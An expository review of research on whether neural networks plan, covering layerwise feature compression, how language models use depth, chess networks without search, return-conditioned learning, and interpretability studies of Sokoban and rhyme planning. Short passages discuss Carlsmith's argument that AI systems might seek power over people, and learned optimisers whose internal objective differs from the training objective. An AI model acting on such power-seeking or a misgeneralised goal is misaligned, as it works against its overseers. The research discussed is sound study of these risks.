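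*The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023) gives a similar proof for networks whose layers only multiply and add. Under conditions that include a balance between the layers, the fuzziness shrinks by at least a constant factor per layer. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) also finds that examples of each class draw together at a geometric rate in such networks, and notes that He and Su had offered no theoretical explanation for their law.

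Classes can separate even when a network is trained without class labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) found that in networks trained on unlabeled handwritten digits, the digits became steadily easier to tell apart over tens of layers. Separating the classes can't have been a goal of these networks, because their training never specified the classes.

In *A Law of Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2024), He and Su later looked for a similar law in language models. They numbered every token in the vocabulary and used a linear formula to predict the next token's number from the values in each layer. The share of the variation that the formula left unexplained fell by a roughly constant factor per layer in GPT, Llama, Mistral and several other model families. They concluded that every layer contributes equally to the prediction.

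The factor can be very close to 1, though. In GPT-1 it was about 0.993, so the unexplained share fell by only about 7 per cent over the model's twelve layers. Token numbers are also an odd target, since tokens with neighbouring numbers need not have similar meanings. The law didn't appear in T5, which learns to fill in missing stretches of text, even when He and Su tested the model on that task.

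### Do later layers build on earlier results?

Steady improvement does not show whether later layers use what earlier layers computed. Someone who wants to name the wife of a novel's author has to identify the author first. If a language model follows the same steps within its layers, the later layers should use the author's name that the earlier ones computed. Questions with more such steps should also need more layers.

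Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for these signs, mainly in a 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. Llama is a residual network, so they could skip one layer and see how much the contributions of later layers changed. These changed considerably when the skipped layer was in the first half of the network but only a little when it was in the second half, although skipping a layer there still affected the model's prediction of the next token.

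They also skipped layers only while the model processed the early part of a text and then measured the effect on the rest. The effect was close to zero for most layers in the second half of the model. When they read off the model's provisional prediction after each layer, it began to resemble the final one at about the middle layer. They concluded that the second half mostly refines the prediction of the next token and doesn't compute results for later use.

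Csordás and colleagues found that models didn't rely more on later layers for harder questions. The average depth of the layers, weighted by each layer's influence on later tokens, didn't increase with the number of steps in a question or the difficulty of a mathematics problem. In a calculation with several operations, the later operations didn't take place in later layers either. Linear formulas could also predict the values in a model with 14 billion parameters from those in one with 1.5 billion. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model does the same work in smaller steps.

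This is the most direct evidence here against treating layers as a series of subgoals, but it has limits. Most of the experiments used ten problems, and the comparisons by difficulty used twenty examples per level. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and newer models may work differently. Csordás and colleagues also found pairs of layers in which one builds directly on the other, and they acknowledge earlier research that found complex mechanisms spanning several layers. Their results describe what these models typically do, so a model may still sometimes compute an intermediate answer and use it.

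When they trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, however, later steps of a calculation did use deeper layers. The effect was stronger in a design called MoEUT, which uses the same weights in many layers, so that a skill learned for one step is available for the next. It was also stronger when the models learned to predict only the answers, and not the much less predictable questions. On multiplication and division problems longer than those in training, learning to predict only the answers raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36 to 63 per cent, and a standard model's from 41 to 48 per cent.

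Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Csordás and colleagues see this as a way around the lack of composition inside the layers, because every layer can then work on an intermediate result the model has already written.

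## Is choosing an action just another mapping from input to output?

The last of the four claims is that a network's output can be an action chosen for its result. The best argument for it starts with the planner:

1. A policy is a mapping from a situation and a goal to an action.
2. Every planner's choices define such a mapping.
3. A large enough network can approximate this mapping.
4. Training on examples can find the weights for such a network.
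5. So a network that learns a mapping can reproduce what a planner does.

A planner's choices define a mapping from input to output, as long as the input includes everything the choices depend on. The planner's model of the world, such as the father's table of actions, is part of that input. So is the time it has to think, if a longer search would change its choice.

Approximation theorems like the one for residual networks support the third premise, but they don't show that a network of practical size is enough. In a town with 1,000 junctions there are 999,000 pairs of start and destination, and a computer can easily store the best first turn for each. But if any of the town's 2,000 stretches of road might be closed, the number of possible maps has more than 600 digits. A network couldn't store an answer for each map, so it would have to compute answers by a method that also works for maps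 it wasn't trained on.

Experiments are needed to show whether training can find such a network. Researchers call the attempt amortisation. They run a large amount of search once, then train a network on the results to answer immediately without searching.

The conclusion is ambiguous, though. "What a planner does" could mean the choices it makes or how it makes them, and the premises are only about the choices.

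### A stored route and a fresh plan

Suppose two commuters can each drive to the same office by two routes. One route goes through the market and over a bridge, in legs of 5 and 10 minutes. The other goes past the station, in legs of 8 and 12 minutes. The first commuter has a stored rule, "turn towards the market". The second looks at an up-to-date map every morning and adds up the times.

| Morning | Fresh plan | Stored route |
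|---|---|---|
| An ordinary day | Via the market, 15 minutes | Via the market, 15 minutes |
| The bridge is closed | Via the station, 20 minutes | To the market, back home and via the station, 30 minutes |
| She needs to catch a train | To the station, 8 minutes | To the office, where she has no business that day |

On ordinary days, nobody could tell the two commuters apart by watching them. Leon Lang's distinction between planning and learning was about the difference between these commuters. The argument from mappings is right about the first row of the table.

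A defender can try to handle the other rows by adding inputs. A network given both the starting point and the destination, and trained on trips to many places, can learn to turn towards the station when the commuter wants to go there. If it also receives a list of closed roads, it can learn to avoid the bridge. This is a fair reply, but the network has to be trained to use such corrections, whereas the planner needs only a corrected map.

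Psychologists have a test for the same difference in animals. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then takes the lever away and makes the pellets unattractive, for instance by pairing them with a drug that causes nausea. When the rat gets the lever back, pressing it brings no pellets, so the rat can't learn during the test that pressing leads to food it now dislikes. If it presses less than a rat that still likes the pellets, its pressing depended on what it expected to get, but if it presses just as much, the pressing was a habit. Rats usually press less after moderate training, but after long training they often press just as much.

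Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, who developed this approach, count an action as goal-directed if it depends on both what the animal knows about the action's effects and how much it wants those effects now. The closed bridge changes the effects of turning towards the market, and the train changes what the commuter wants.

A network that takes the destination as an input would seem to pass this test, since its output changes with the destination. A printed table with a row for every destination would pass too, so the test can show that a choice depends on the current goal, but not that anything compared possible futures to make it. To learn more, an experimenter has to make a change that the training didn't cover and keep the weights fixed so that the network can't learn during the test.

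### Chess without search

Chess is a good test of amortisation because it has far too many positions to memorise. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took 10 million games from the website Lichess. For every legal move in every position, the chess program Stockfish 16 searched ahead for a twentieth of a second and estimated the chance of winning. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict the estimate from the position and the move.

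To choose a move, their program runs the network once for every legal move and plays the one with the highest prediction. It therefore compares alternatives, but it has no code that works out which positions might follow.

The network played blitz, a fast form of chess, against people on Lichess and reached a rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, most of which require a series of correct moves. Memorization can't explain the puzzle score, because only 1.33 per cent of the starting positions were in the training data.

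But against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer several possible explanations. People often resign in hopeless positions, while programs play on, so the network can still spoil a winning position. Most people on Lichess rarely play programs, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. Programs may also exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

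The label "grandmaster" also needs some caution. Ruoss and colleagues use it for play against people. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) uses it for a 15-layer network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, which won all five games against a player rated above 2100. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski prefer "master" in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026). They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at the slow pace of serious tournaments.

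A tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran among programs gives some idea of what search adds. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91 per cent of the points. AlphaZero, from Google DeepMind, and Leela Chess Zero both combine networks with a search, so it is possible to switch the search off:

| Program | Best network without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
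| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |

The new transformer had a tournament rating of 2299, while Stockfish, given the same thinking time it had used to produce the training data, had a rating of 2711. The transformer had learned a great deal from Stockfish's search, but not enough to replace it. Comparisons are rough because the programs differ in their training and in the information they have about earlier moves.

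Stockfish can report whether a position is a forced win in three moves or in five, but the training data recorded both as a 100 per cent chance of winning. In one game, the network could have forced mate in three but chose a move that led to mate in five. That move would still have won if the network had kept to the same plan, but it has no record of its earlier choices and starts again at every move. It can therefore switch between winning plans without finishing any of them, and may end up with a draw or even a loss.

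Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move whenever the network and Stockfish both gave all of the network's top five moves a winning chance above 99 per cent. So the system that played on Lichess used a little search, but only in games it had practically won. A planner that had found the mate in three could have played the next move of its plan.

### Imitating a search is not the same as playing well without one

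Miłosz and colleagues give another reason why a network that copies a planner's choices may not match the planner's results. Leela's network learned to predict how often a search had examined each move. The move a search selects isn't always best for a player who can't search. For example, a sacrifice may win only if the player finds four difficult moves afterwards. The search will find them, but a network that copies the sacrifice may not. The training games were also played with search, and a network that plays less accurately reaches positions that were rare in those games.

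To address both problems, they let the network play against itself without search and rewarded it for winning. They also penalised it for abandoning moves that the original network had rated as promising, because a move it never tries can't earn a reward. After about 2,000 training steps, its accuracy had risen from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent on 100,000 puzzles, and from 77 to 81 per cent on puzzles with a forced mate in four moves. Its playing strength stayed the same or improved slightly.

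Another copy, trained on puzzles alone, made the largest gains on tactical puzzles in the study but lost roughly 260 rating points. A puzzle is like a single row in the commuter's table, because someone has already chosen a position with a win to find. During a game, a player has to reach such positions first. So even a very high score on puzzles doesn't show that a network has reproduced the planner's mapping.

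### Changing the start and the goal

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, came closer to testing what happens when the circumstances and the goal change. They trained another transformer with about 270 million weights on the same collection of games, but this one output a move directly instead of estimating the value of each move. They then had it play two chess variants it had never trained on.

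In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, but the goal is still checkmate. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still tries to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing everything White has.

| Game | Legal moves | Place among six programs | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 6th | 1178 |

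The other five programs in each tournament were weakened versions of Stockfish, or of a relative of Stockfish that can play Horde. The network still moved the pieces correctly, but much of its strategy didn't transfer to Horde. In Chess960 it did worse against programs that search, but hardly any worse against its opponents on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suspect that this is because people also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffled starting position hurt them as well.

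The researchers were struck that the network did better in Horde as Black, with the new goal, than as White. It won 31 of 250 games as White. The paper's text reports 76 wins as Black, but its results table implies only 45, and 76 seems to be the total for both colours. The better result as Black is weak evidence that the network adapted to a new goal, because capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too, and what it had learned there also served the new goal. The only sign of the change in the network's input was the missing white king.

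The comparison is only partly unfair to the network. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde at all, because its goal is checkmate and there is no white king to checkmate. Programmers had to build the new rules and goal into its relative. But once they had, the same kind of search could pursue the new goal without examples of good Horde play. In the network, whatever corresponds to the goal is spread through weights fitted to ordinary chess, so there is no separate part to replace.

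### Asking a network for an outcome

A more flexible approach is to make the goal an input. In goal-conditioned supervised learning, a program takes a record of someone's actions and treats the state they ended in as if it had been their goal. If a driver got lost and ended up at the station, the record becomes an example of how to get to the station. A network learns from such records to predict the action from the current state and the goal. To use it, someone enters the state they want to reach, and the network predicts an action.

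The Decision Transformer does the same with the total reward, or return. It learns which actions came before high and low returns, and the user then asks it for a high return. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a small ordinary network matches it on most tasks in a standard set of simulated movement problems, so its success seems to come from asking for a return rather than from the transformer.

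With these methods, the same network gives different actions for different goals. It picks actions that people took when the goal was reached, but those actions wouldn't always bring the goal about, so the methods don't prove that supervised learning can replace planning.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what such a network learns from unlimited data. In state s, with a requested return g, the probability that it takes action a is proportional to

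β(a | s) × P(g | s, a)

where β(a | s) is how often the people in the records took that action there, and P(g | s, a) is how often the requested return followed when they did.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, show how this goes wrong in a gambling game. A player has three options, and the records contain each equally often. One option always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that its average is −2.5. The remaining option never pays exactly 1. If someone asks the network for a return of 1, the safe option gets a weight of ⅓ × 1 and the gamble gets ⅓ × ½. The network therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is

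⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

More data won't help, because the network learns only from gamblers who won. The same problem can arise when the goal is a state, such as being at the office by nine. Some of the trips that arrived on time may have crossed a railway line just before the barrier came down, and copying them will often mean getting held up at the crossing.

Paster and colleagues prove that this kind of training reliably achieves a goal only if knowing that the goal was reached gives no information about how the chance events turned out. They therefore group the records so that a record's group gives no information about luck, and train the network on each group's average return. This raised the score from about 0 to the maximum of 1 in the gambling game, and from 0.57 to 0.81 of the maximum in the number puzzle 2048, where new tiles appear at random. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022)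 also tries to separate what an agent controls from what it doesn't, by training on a learned summary of the future instead of the return.

Without such corrections, the method works best when chance plays little part and the records contain enough good examples. Brandfonbrener and colleagues express this as a limit on how far the average return can fall below the requested one:

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

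Here H is the number of steps, each with a reward of at most 1, and ε is the largest chance that a step has an unusual result. α is the smallest share of records, across all starting points, that have the requested return. After each step, the requested return must also be reduced by the reward the network just received. With 10 steps, a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unusual result and a tenth of the records having the requested return, the shortfall is at most 1.2. If only a hundredth of the records have it, the limit is 10.2, which guarantees nothing because the highest possible return is 10. With no chance events, the shortfall is zero, provided that the records contain the requested return and the network learns them perfectly.

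Even without chance events, good examples can be extremely rare. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a task of H steps in which a network needs on the order of 10^(H/2) records to learn the better first action, which is 10 billion records for 20 steps. The network must be trained on whole runs that went well, while a method based on dynamic programming can learn about each step separately and combine the results to work out the best run.

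For the same reason, these networks can't in general join parts of different records into a better whole. Suppose one recorded driver went from home through the market to the office, and another from the school through the market to the station. A planner can join the two routes at the market and drive from home to the station. A network trained to copy the turns that led from a given start to a given destination has no example of that trip. It may guess correctly if similar places call for similar turns, but the training method doesn't require it to.

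### Learning to act and acting

Perhaps planning and labelling photographs are alike mainly in how machines learn to do them. In *The New Associationism* (2026), Rothschild argues that supervised learning is at the core of a wide range of current systems, including programs that play games. Winning a chess game gives a program almost no guidance about which of its forty moves were good, so programs learn to predict how promising each position is. The target for each prediction can be the game's eventual result or the program's own estimate a few moves later, and it serves the same purpose as the label "cat" on a photograph. Once the program predicts well, it can use its predictions to choose moves.

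Rothschild knows that this could become trivial, since nearly any learning problem can be given some score. He claims that people have found versions of these problems that networks can solve, and that they might have failed to find them. He notes that general-purpose networks don't recover Newton's laws from observations of moving bodies without special help.

This supports the fourth premise of the argument, that training can find the mapping. It doesn't support the idea that choosing is only computing a learned mapping, and he doesn't claim that it does. He describes supervised learning as one component of larger systems, and he separates slow training from what the trained system does afterwards. AlphaZero's networks learn from targets, but the search that uses them is an ordinary, untrained program. Much earlier, in *Supervised Learning*, Werbos had called supervised learning a building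 block for systems that control and plan.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun has long argued that the larger system matters most, and that a machine should choose its actions by optimising them against a world model's predictions at the moment of choice, as the trolley program did. A network that answers in a fixed number of steps does the same amount of computation for an easy choice as for a hard one. LeCun also sees a place for amortisation, and has proposed training a policy to imitate the results of such planning, much as a learner driver gradually stops having to think about every turn. On his account, the policy handles familiar situations, but the machine still needs to plan in new ones.

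The results from chess fit this division of labour fairly well. The networks do very well without search on positions like those in their training, improve when search is added, and struggle most when the game changes. These results don't show that a fixed pass could never be enough, because a larger network with more varied training might do better on all the tests.

### Time to think

Some of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "planning", as an exchange about Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* showed. The report examines the argument that advanced AI systems might seek power over people because power would help them reach their goals. Planning matters to that argument because a system that models the results of its actions could predict that power would be useful.

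In the comments on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, a reviewer called Ben compared two versions of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One uses a tree search to simulate how the game might continue, and the other chooses moves using only its network. Ben thought that only the version with the search clearly plans, even if both play equally well. He can find a better chess move by imagining one continuation after another, without learning anything new about chess, but AlphaGo without its search has no setting for spending longer on a move.

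Ben allowed that a network might plan in a looser sense, if the computations in a single pass were roughly equivalent to a search. But a search usually involves many steps in sequence, and he doubted that eight layers were enough to do much of it. Another commenter replied that a program gets much of the benefit of search after examining relatively few positions, and that a network can use the same layers repeatedly. He also cited work suggesting that a network can absorb the benefits of search without becoming enormous.

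Ruoss and colleagues compared networks with the same total number of weights but different depths. With two layers, the networks solved 54.7 per cent of a set of puzzles; with eight, 79.5 per cent; with sixteen, 81.3 per cent; and with thirty-two, 79.5 per cent. Depth clearly helps, but these networks gained nothing from the extra room for sequential steps beyond about sixteen layers.

A network can also spend more time on a choice without any change to its weights. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024) trains language models to do this in two ways. In external planning, a separate search procedure queries the model about possible moves. In internal planning, the model writes out possible continuations as text before choosing a move. Each pass through the layers is still a fixed mapping, but the number of passes can grow with the difficulty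 of the choice.

Carlsmith preferred the looser sense, in which it is enough that something like a simulation takes place and the output depends on it in the right way. He took Ben to also require that the simulation improve the system's policy, so that the system might do better if it met the same problem again. Carlsmith agreed that such a system is more worrying, because its behaviour can change without new data. But he thought a system could notice the advantages of power in a single round of simulation, without improving its policy.

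People can often check whether a program plans in Ben's sense by giving it more time and seeing whether its choices improve. To check whether a network plans in Carlsmith's sense, they have to find out what it computes between its input and its output.

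## Can training on inputs and outputs produce a network that plans?

A process without foresight can produce something that plans, as natural selection produced people. So finding planning inside a trained network wouldn't show that gradient descent plans.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through weights for ones that give a low loss, and they call it the base optimiser. If the network it produces runs a search of its own, they call that network a mesa-optimiser, choosing "mesa" as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs, and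 doesn't imply a smaller agent inside it.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser by its internal workings. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the searching. They think the same is generally true of networks that label images.

A mesa-optimiser's own objective may also differ from the one used in training. Suppose a program learns to reach the door in a series of mazes, and every door happens to be red. It might be searching for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a maze with a blue door. In 2019 this was mostly a theoretical concern. Hubinger and colleagues could point to networks that ran a search, but people had designed the search into them.

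### How to find a plan inside a network

In most tests for planning, researchers look for a representation of something the network will do later, change that representation, and check whether this affects what the network does, both at that later step and before it.

Reading out a future step from a network isn't enough to show that the network plans. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a language model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its later tokens, but writing them takes no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the network never uses.

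Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for latent planning. The first is forward planning, in which the model represents a later word or concept and that representation causes it to produce the word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would probably have written "is" without it, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

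Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn a similar idea into a procedure. They use a second network to break the model's hidden representations down into features, which are components that people can often interpret, such as one for rabbits. A feature counts as planning if it passes two tests:

- **Future-token encoding.** Translated directly into the model's vocabulary, the feature points to a token that the model will write later.
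- **Precursor influence.** If researchers suppress the feature early on, the next token changes, at least one token on the way to the later one changes, and the later one disappears.

Nainani and colleagues call it improvisation when a feature points to a later token but affects the output only immediately before that token appears. They leave a case undecided if suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense, or if the later token was already in the prompt, since the model may just be attending to it there.

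### Pushing boxes

The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to finish. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play by rewarding it for getting boxes onto targets. They gave it no model of the game and no search procedure. The network had three layers, which it ran three times before each move, and it kept some of its hidden values from one move to the next.

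After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99 per cent of new levels. Its training levels all had four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. Guez and colleagues also made it stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The board didn't change during those steps, but the network kept computing, and it then solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. So the network passes the test for planning in Ben's sense.

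*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) repeated the training and found that this benefit appeared within the first 70 million steps. With more training, the benefit kept growing on hard levels but shrank on medium ones, perhaps because the network no longer needed the extra time on them.

Guez and colleagues deliberately judged planning by behaviour alone. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to find out what the network was computing. For each square of the board, the probes predicted whether a box would later be pushed off it and in which direction, and whether the player would step onto it and from which side. They were far more accurate when given the network's hidden values than when given the board itself. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually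 formed connected routes from boxes to targets. After the network ran for five steps without moving, the arrows predicted its later actions more accurately.

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the network's route in levels where it normally took the shorter of two routes. They altered the hidden values so that the short route read as "never" and the first square of the long route had an arrow pointing along it. They counted the change as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also changed the hidden values by similar amounts in random directions.

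| Route changed | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The player's, random change | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| A box's, random change | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random changes succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets. But the targeted changes did better in every layer, with the widest gap in the last.

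Bush and colleagues also watched the arrows change as the network ran. In some levels, the arrows first showed a short route for a box, then switched to a longer one when the short route turned out to be blocked. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, though this part of their evidence consists of examples, not measurements.

### How the Sokoban network builds its routes

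In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues traced much of this process in the weights of a network with the same design. The network's hidden values form 96 grids, called channels, each with one value for every square of the board. In some channels, a high value on a square means that a box there will go right, and in others that it will go down. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, a "down" channel is active on the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel on the next two.

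Taufeeque and colleagues classed 59 of the channels as path channels. When they erased what these channels had stored from earlier moves, the network's success rate on medium levels fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference, because erasing what was stored in 37 of them, chosen at random, still lowered the success rate by 41.3 per cent.

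The network builds a route roughly as follows:

1. It activates a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Small sets of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan-extension kernels, spread this activity to neighbouring squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Some continue in a straight line and others turn a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along a route that has run into trouble and erase it, which leaves room for another.
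4. If two routes for the same box remain, each suppresses the other, and the stronger one wins.

Nobody programmed any of these steps. The extension kernels also contain part of a world model, because they encode which square a box or player will reach by moving in a given direction. To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues strengthened the kernels by a factor of 1.4 so that the network could maintain longer routes. It then solved a level on a 40-by-40 board, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

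The network's method differs from those of planning programs that people write. The General Problem Solver worked on one subgoal at a time, while this network extends many pieces of route at once and from both ends. A textbook search program would also measure the length of each route and choose the shortest. In training, the network lost a little reward for every move, so shorter routes were better, but the activity in its path channels doesn't reflect a route's length. The network tends to choose shorter routes because they join up sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

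They conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser that acts in an environment. It does choose among possible routes, but Hubinger and colleagues also required an objective that is explicitly represented in the system. The path channels partly meet this requirement, because targets add positive values and obstacles add negative ones. The preference for short routes, though, comes from how the activity spreads, and the channels don't represent it as a score. Whether the network is a mesa-optimiser therefore depends on how strictly one reads "explicitly represented". The network better fits this comparison's use of the word "planning", since it picks moves because of where they lead.

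But this is a small network for a small game, and its grids of hidden values match the board's layout, which makes a map of routes easy to learn. Taufeeque and colleagues found similar mechanisms in four more networks they trained separately. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another kind of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network can learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

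Research on chess provides a partial answer. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the Leela Chess Zero network, which is of the general type used in language models, with its search switched off. In positions where it rated one line of play as clearly best, a simple probe could identify the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Changing the network's activity on the squares involved in those later moves had an unusually large effect on its current move. Some of the network's strength without search therefore seems to come from looking ahead inside its layers. Bush and colleagues note that the study found lookahead but didn't investigate whether the network can plan in a wider sense.

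### Choosing the rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces one token at a time, so it could in principle write a poem without planning how a line will end. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested whether their model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes this way. They gave it the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

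As Nainani and colleagues describe the experiment, features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had started the second line. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model ended the line with "a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, so the result meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

Nainani and colleagues gave the same opening to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller Google model with about 2 billion weights. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which also rhymes, but no feature passed both of their tests at any point in the line. Some features responded to sounds such as "et" and others to words of compulsion such as "had to". The features that pointed to "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme from these clues at that point.

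The same small model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to write Python code to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from 0, so the code needed a 1 to refer to that element. A feature pointing to this "1" was already active when the model wrote "sorted", several tokens earlier. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket where it would have put a comma, never wrote the "1", and produced a program that failed its test. The model improvised in other tasks, and sometimes it switched between planning and improvising from one token to the next within a task.

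### Bigger models, and where the plan is kept

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same thing in five models from the Qwen-3 family, which have from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Their simplest task was to continue sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". The next words should be "an accountant", and the model can get "an" right only if the coming word affects its choice. The two smallest models always wrote "a". The middle two, with 4 and 8 billion weights, sometimes wrote "an" where it was needed, and the largest did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

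The larger models had features for "accountant" active before they wrote "a" or "an". Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an". When a model had wrongly written "a", making the features five times as strong often corrected the mistake. Neither change had much effect on sentences that needed "a", perhaps because "a" is so common that the models write it by default.

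Planning a whole line was harder. The largest model found a proper rhyme for about 60 per cent of opening lines. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyming sound at the end of the first line, the model switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so it did plan forward. To test for backward planning, they took the second lines written after this change, cut off the last word, and checked whether the model was more likely to produce the new rhyme after these lines than after the original ones. It was about equally likely after either.

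The model showed some planning over shorter stretches. A few features produced a set phrase leading up to a coming word, such as "in the night" for "night". Otherwise, the model started the second line with little planning and looked back for the sound it needed near the end of the line.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked where models store the rhyme. They tested fourteen models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights. In one example, the first line ends in "a sudden sense of fright". They ran the model again with "fear" in place of "fright", copied its hidden values at one position from the second run into the first, and checked whether the next line now rhymed with "fear". After one such copy, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". They tested two positions separately, the last word of the first line and the line break after it.

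| Model | New rhyme after a change at the last word | New rhyme after a change at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the first word of the next line. The information at the line break affected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B. The other models relied on the last word of the first line throughout, and the measured effect at the line break never exceeded 7 per cent for any of them. Size alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model has more than twice as many weights as Gemma-3-27B.

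In Gemma-3-27B, the rhyme's influence moves from the last word to the line break at about layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced most of this shift to five attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position to another. Replacing only what these heads carried from the last word produced the new rhyme 57 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for replacing everything at the line break in the most effective single layer.

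However, their experiment used only five pairs of opening lines, and it measured whether the rhyme changed, not whether the words before it changed. It therefore shows forward planning in Gemma-3-27B but doesn't test for backward planning. The model may be storing the required sound at the line break without having chosen a word.

That leaves Claude 3.5 Haiku as the only one of these models with good evidence of planning across a line of verse. The 14-billion-weight Qwen-3 model plans reliably only over a word or two, and Gemma-2-2B plans when writing some programs. All of them are smaller or older than the leading models of 2026, which may plan more.

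### When training gives no reason to plan

Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan showed in 2024 that training a network to predict the next token can fail on a task that needs only one planned step. The network receives a shuffled list of the links in a star-shaped map, which has several arms leading out from a centre. It also receives a goal, which is the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to that goal. Only the first step involves a choice, which a planner could make by starting at the goal and following the links back to the centre.

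Ordinary training doesn't push the network to plan the path. While it learns to predict the third place on the path, it receives the correct first and second places as part of its input, a practice called teacher forcing. It only has to look up which new place is linked to the second. It soon learns to do this for every step except the first, and then it has nothing more to learn from the later steps. The first step by itself is very hard to learn, because the network would have to trace the whole arm at once. Trained networks ended up guessing it. With five arms, they would be right about a fifth of the time, even on maps like those they trained on.

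Researchers have found ways to overcome this failure. If the network writes the path backward from the goal, every step becomes a simple lookup, much as the planning program for the father with the flat battery worked back from the school to the telephone. Bachmann and Nagarajan also had some success hiding the correct earlier steps during training, so that the network had to predict the whole path without them. Later in 2024, Edward Hu and colleagues solved the task with a design called the Belief State Transformer, which learns to predict both the token after a beginning and the token before an ending.

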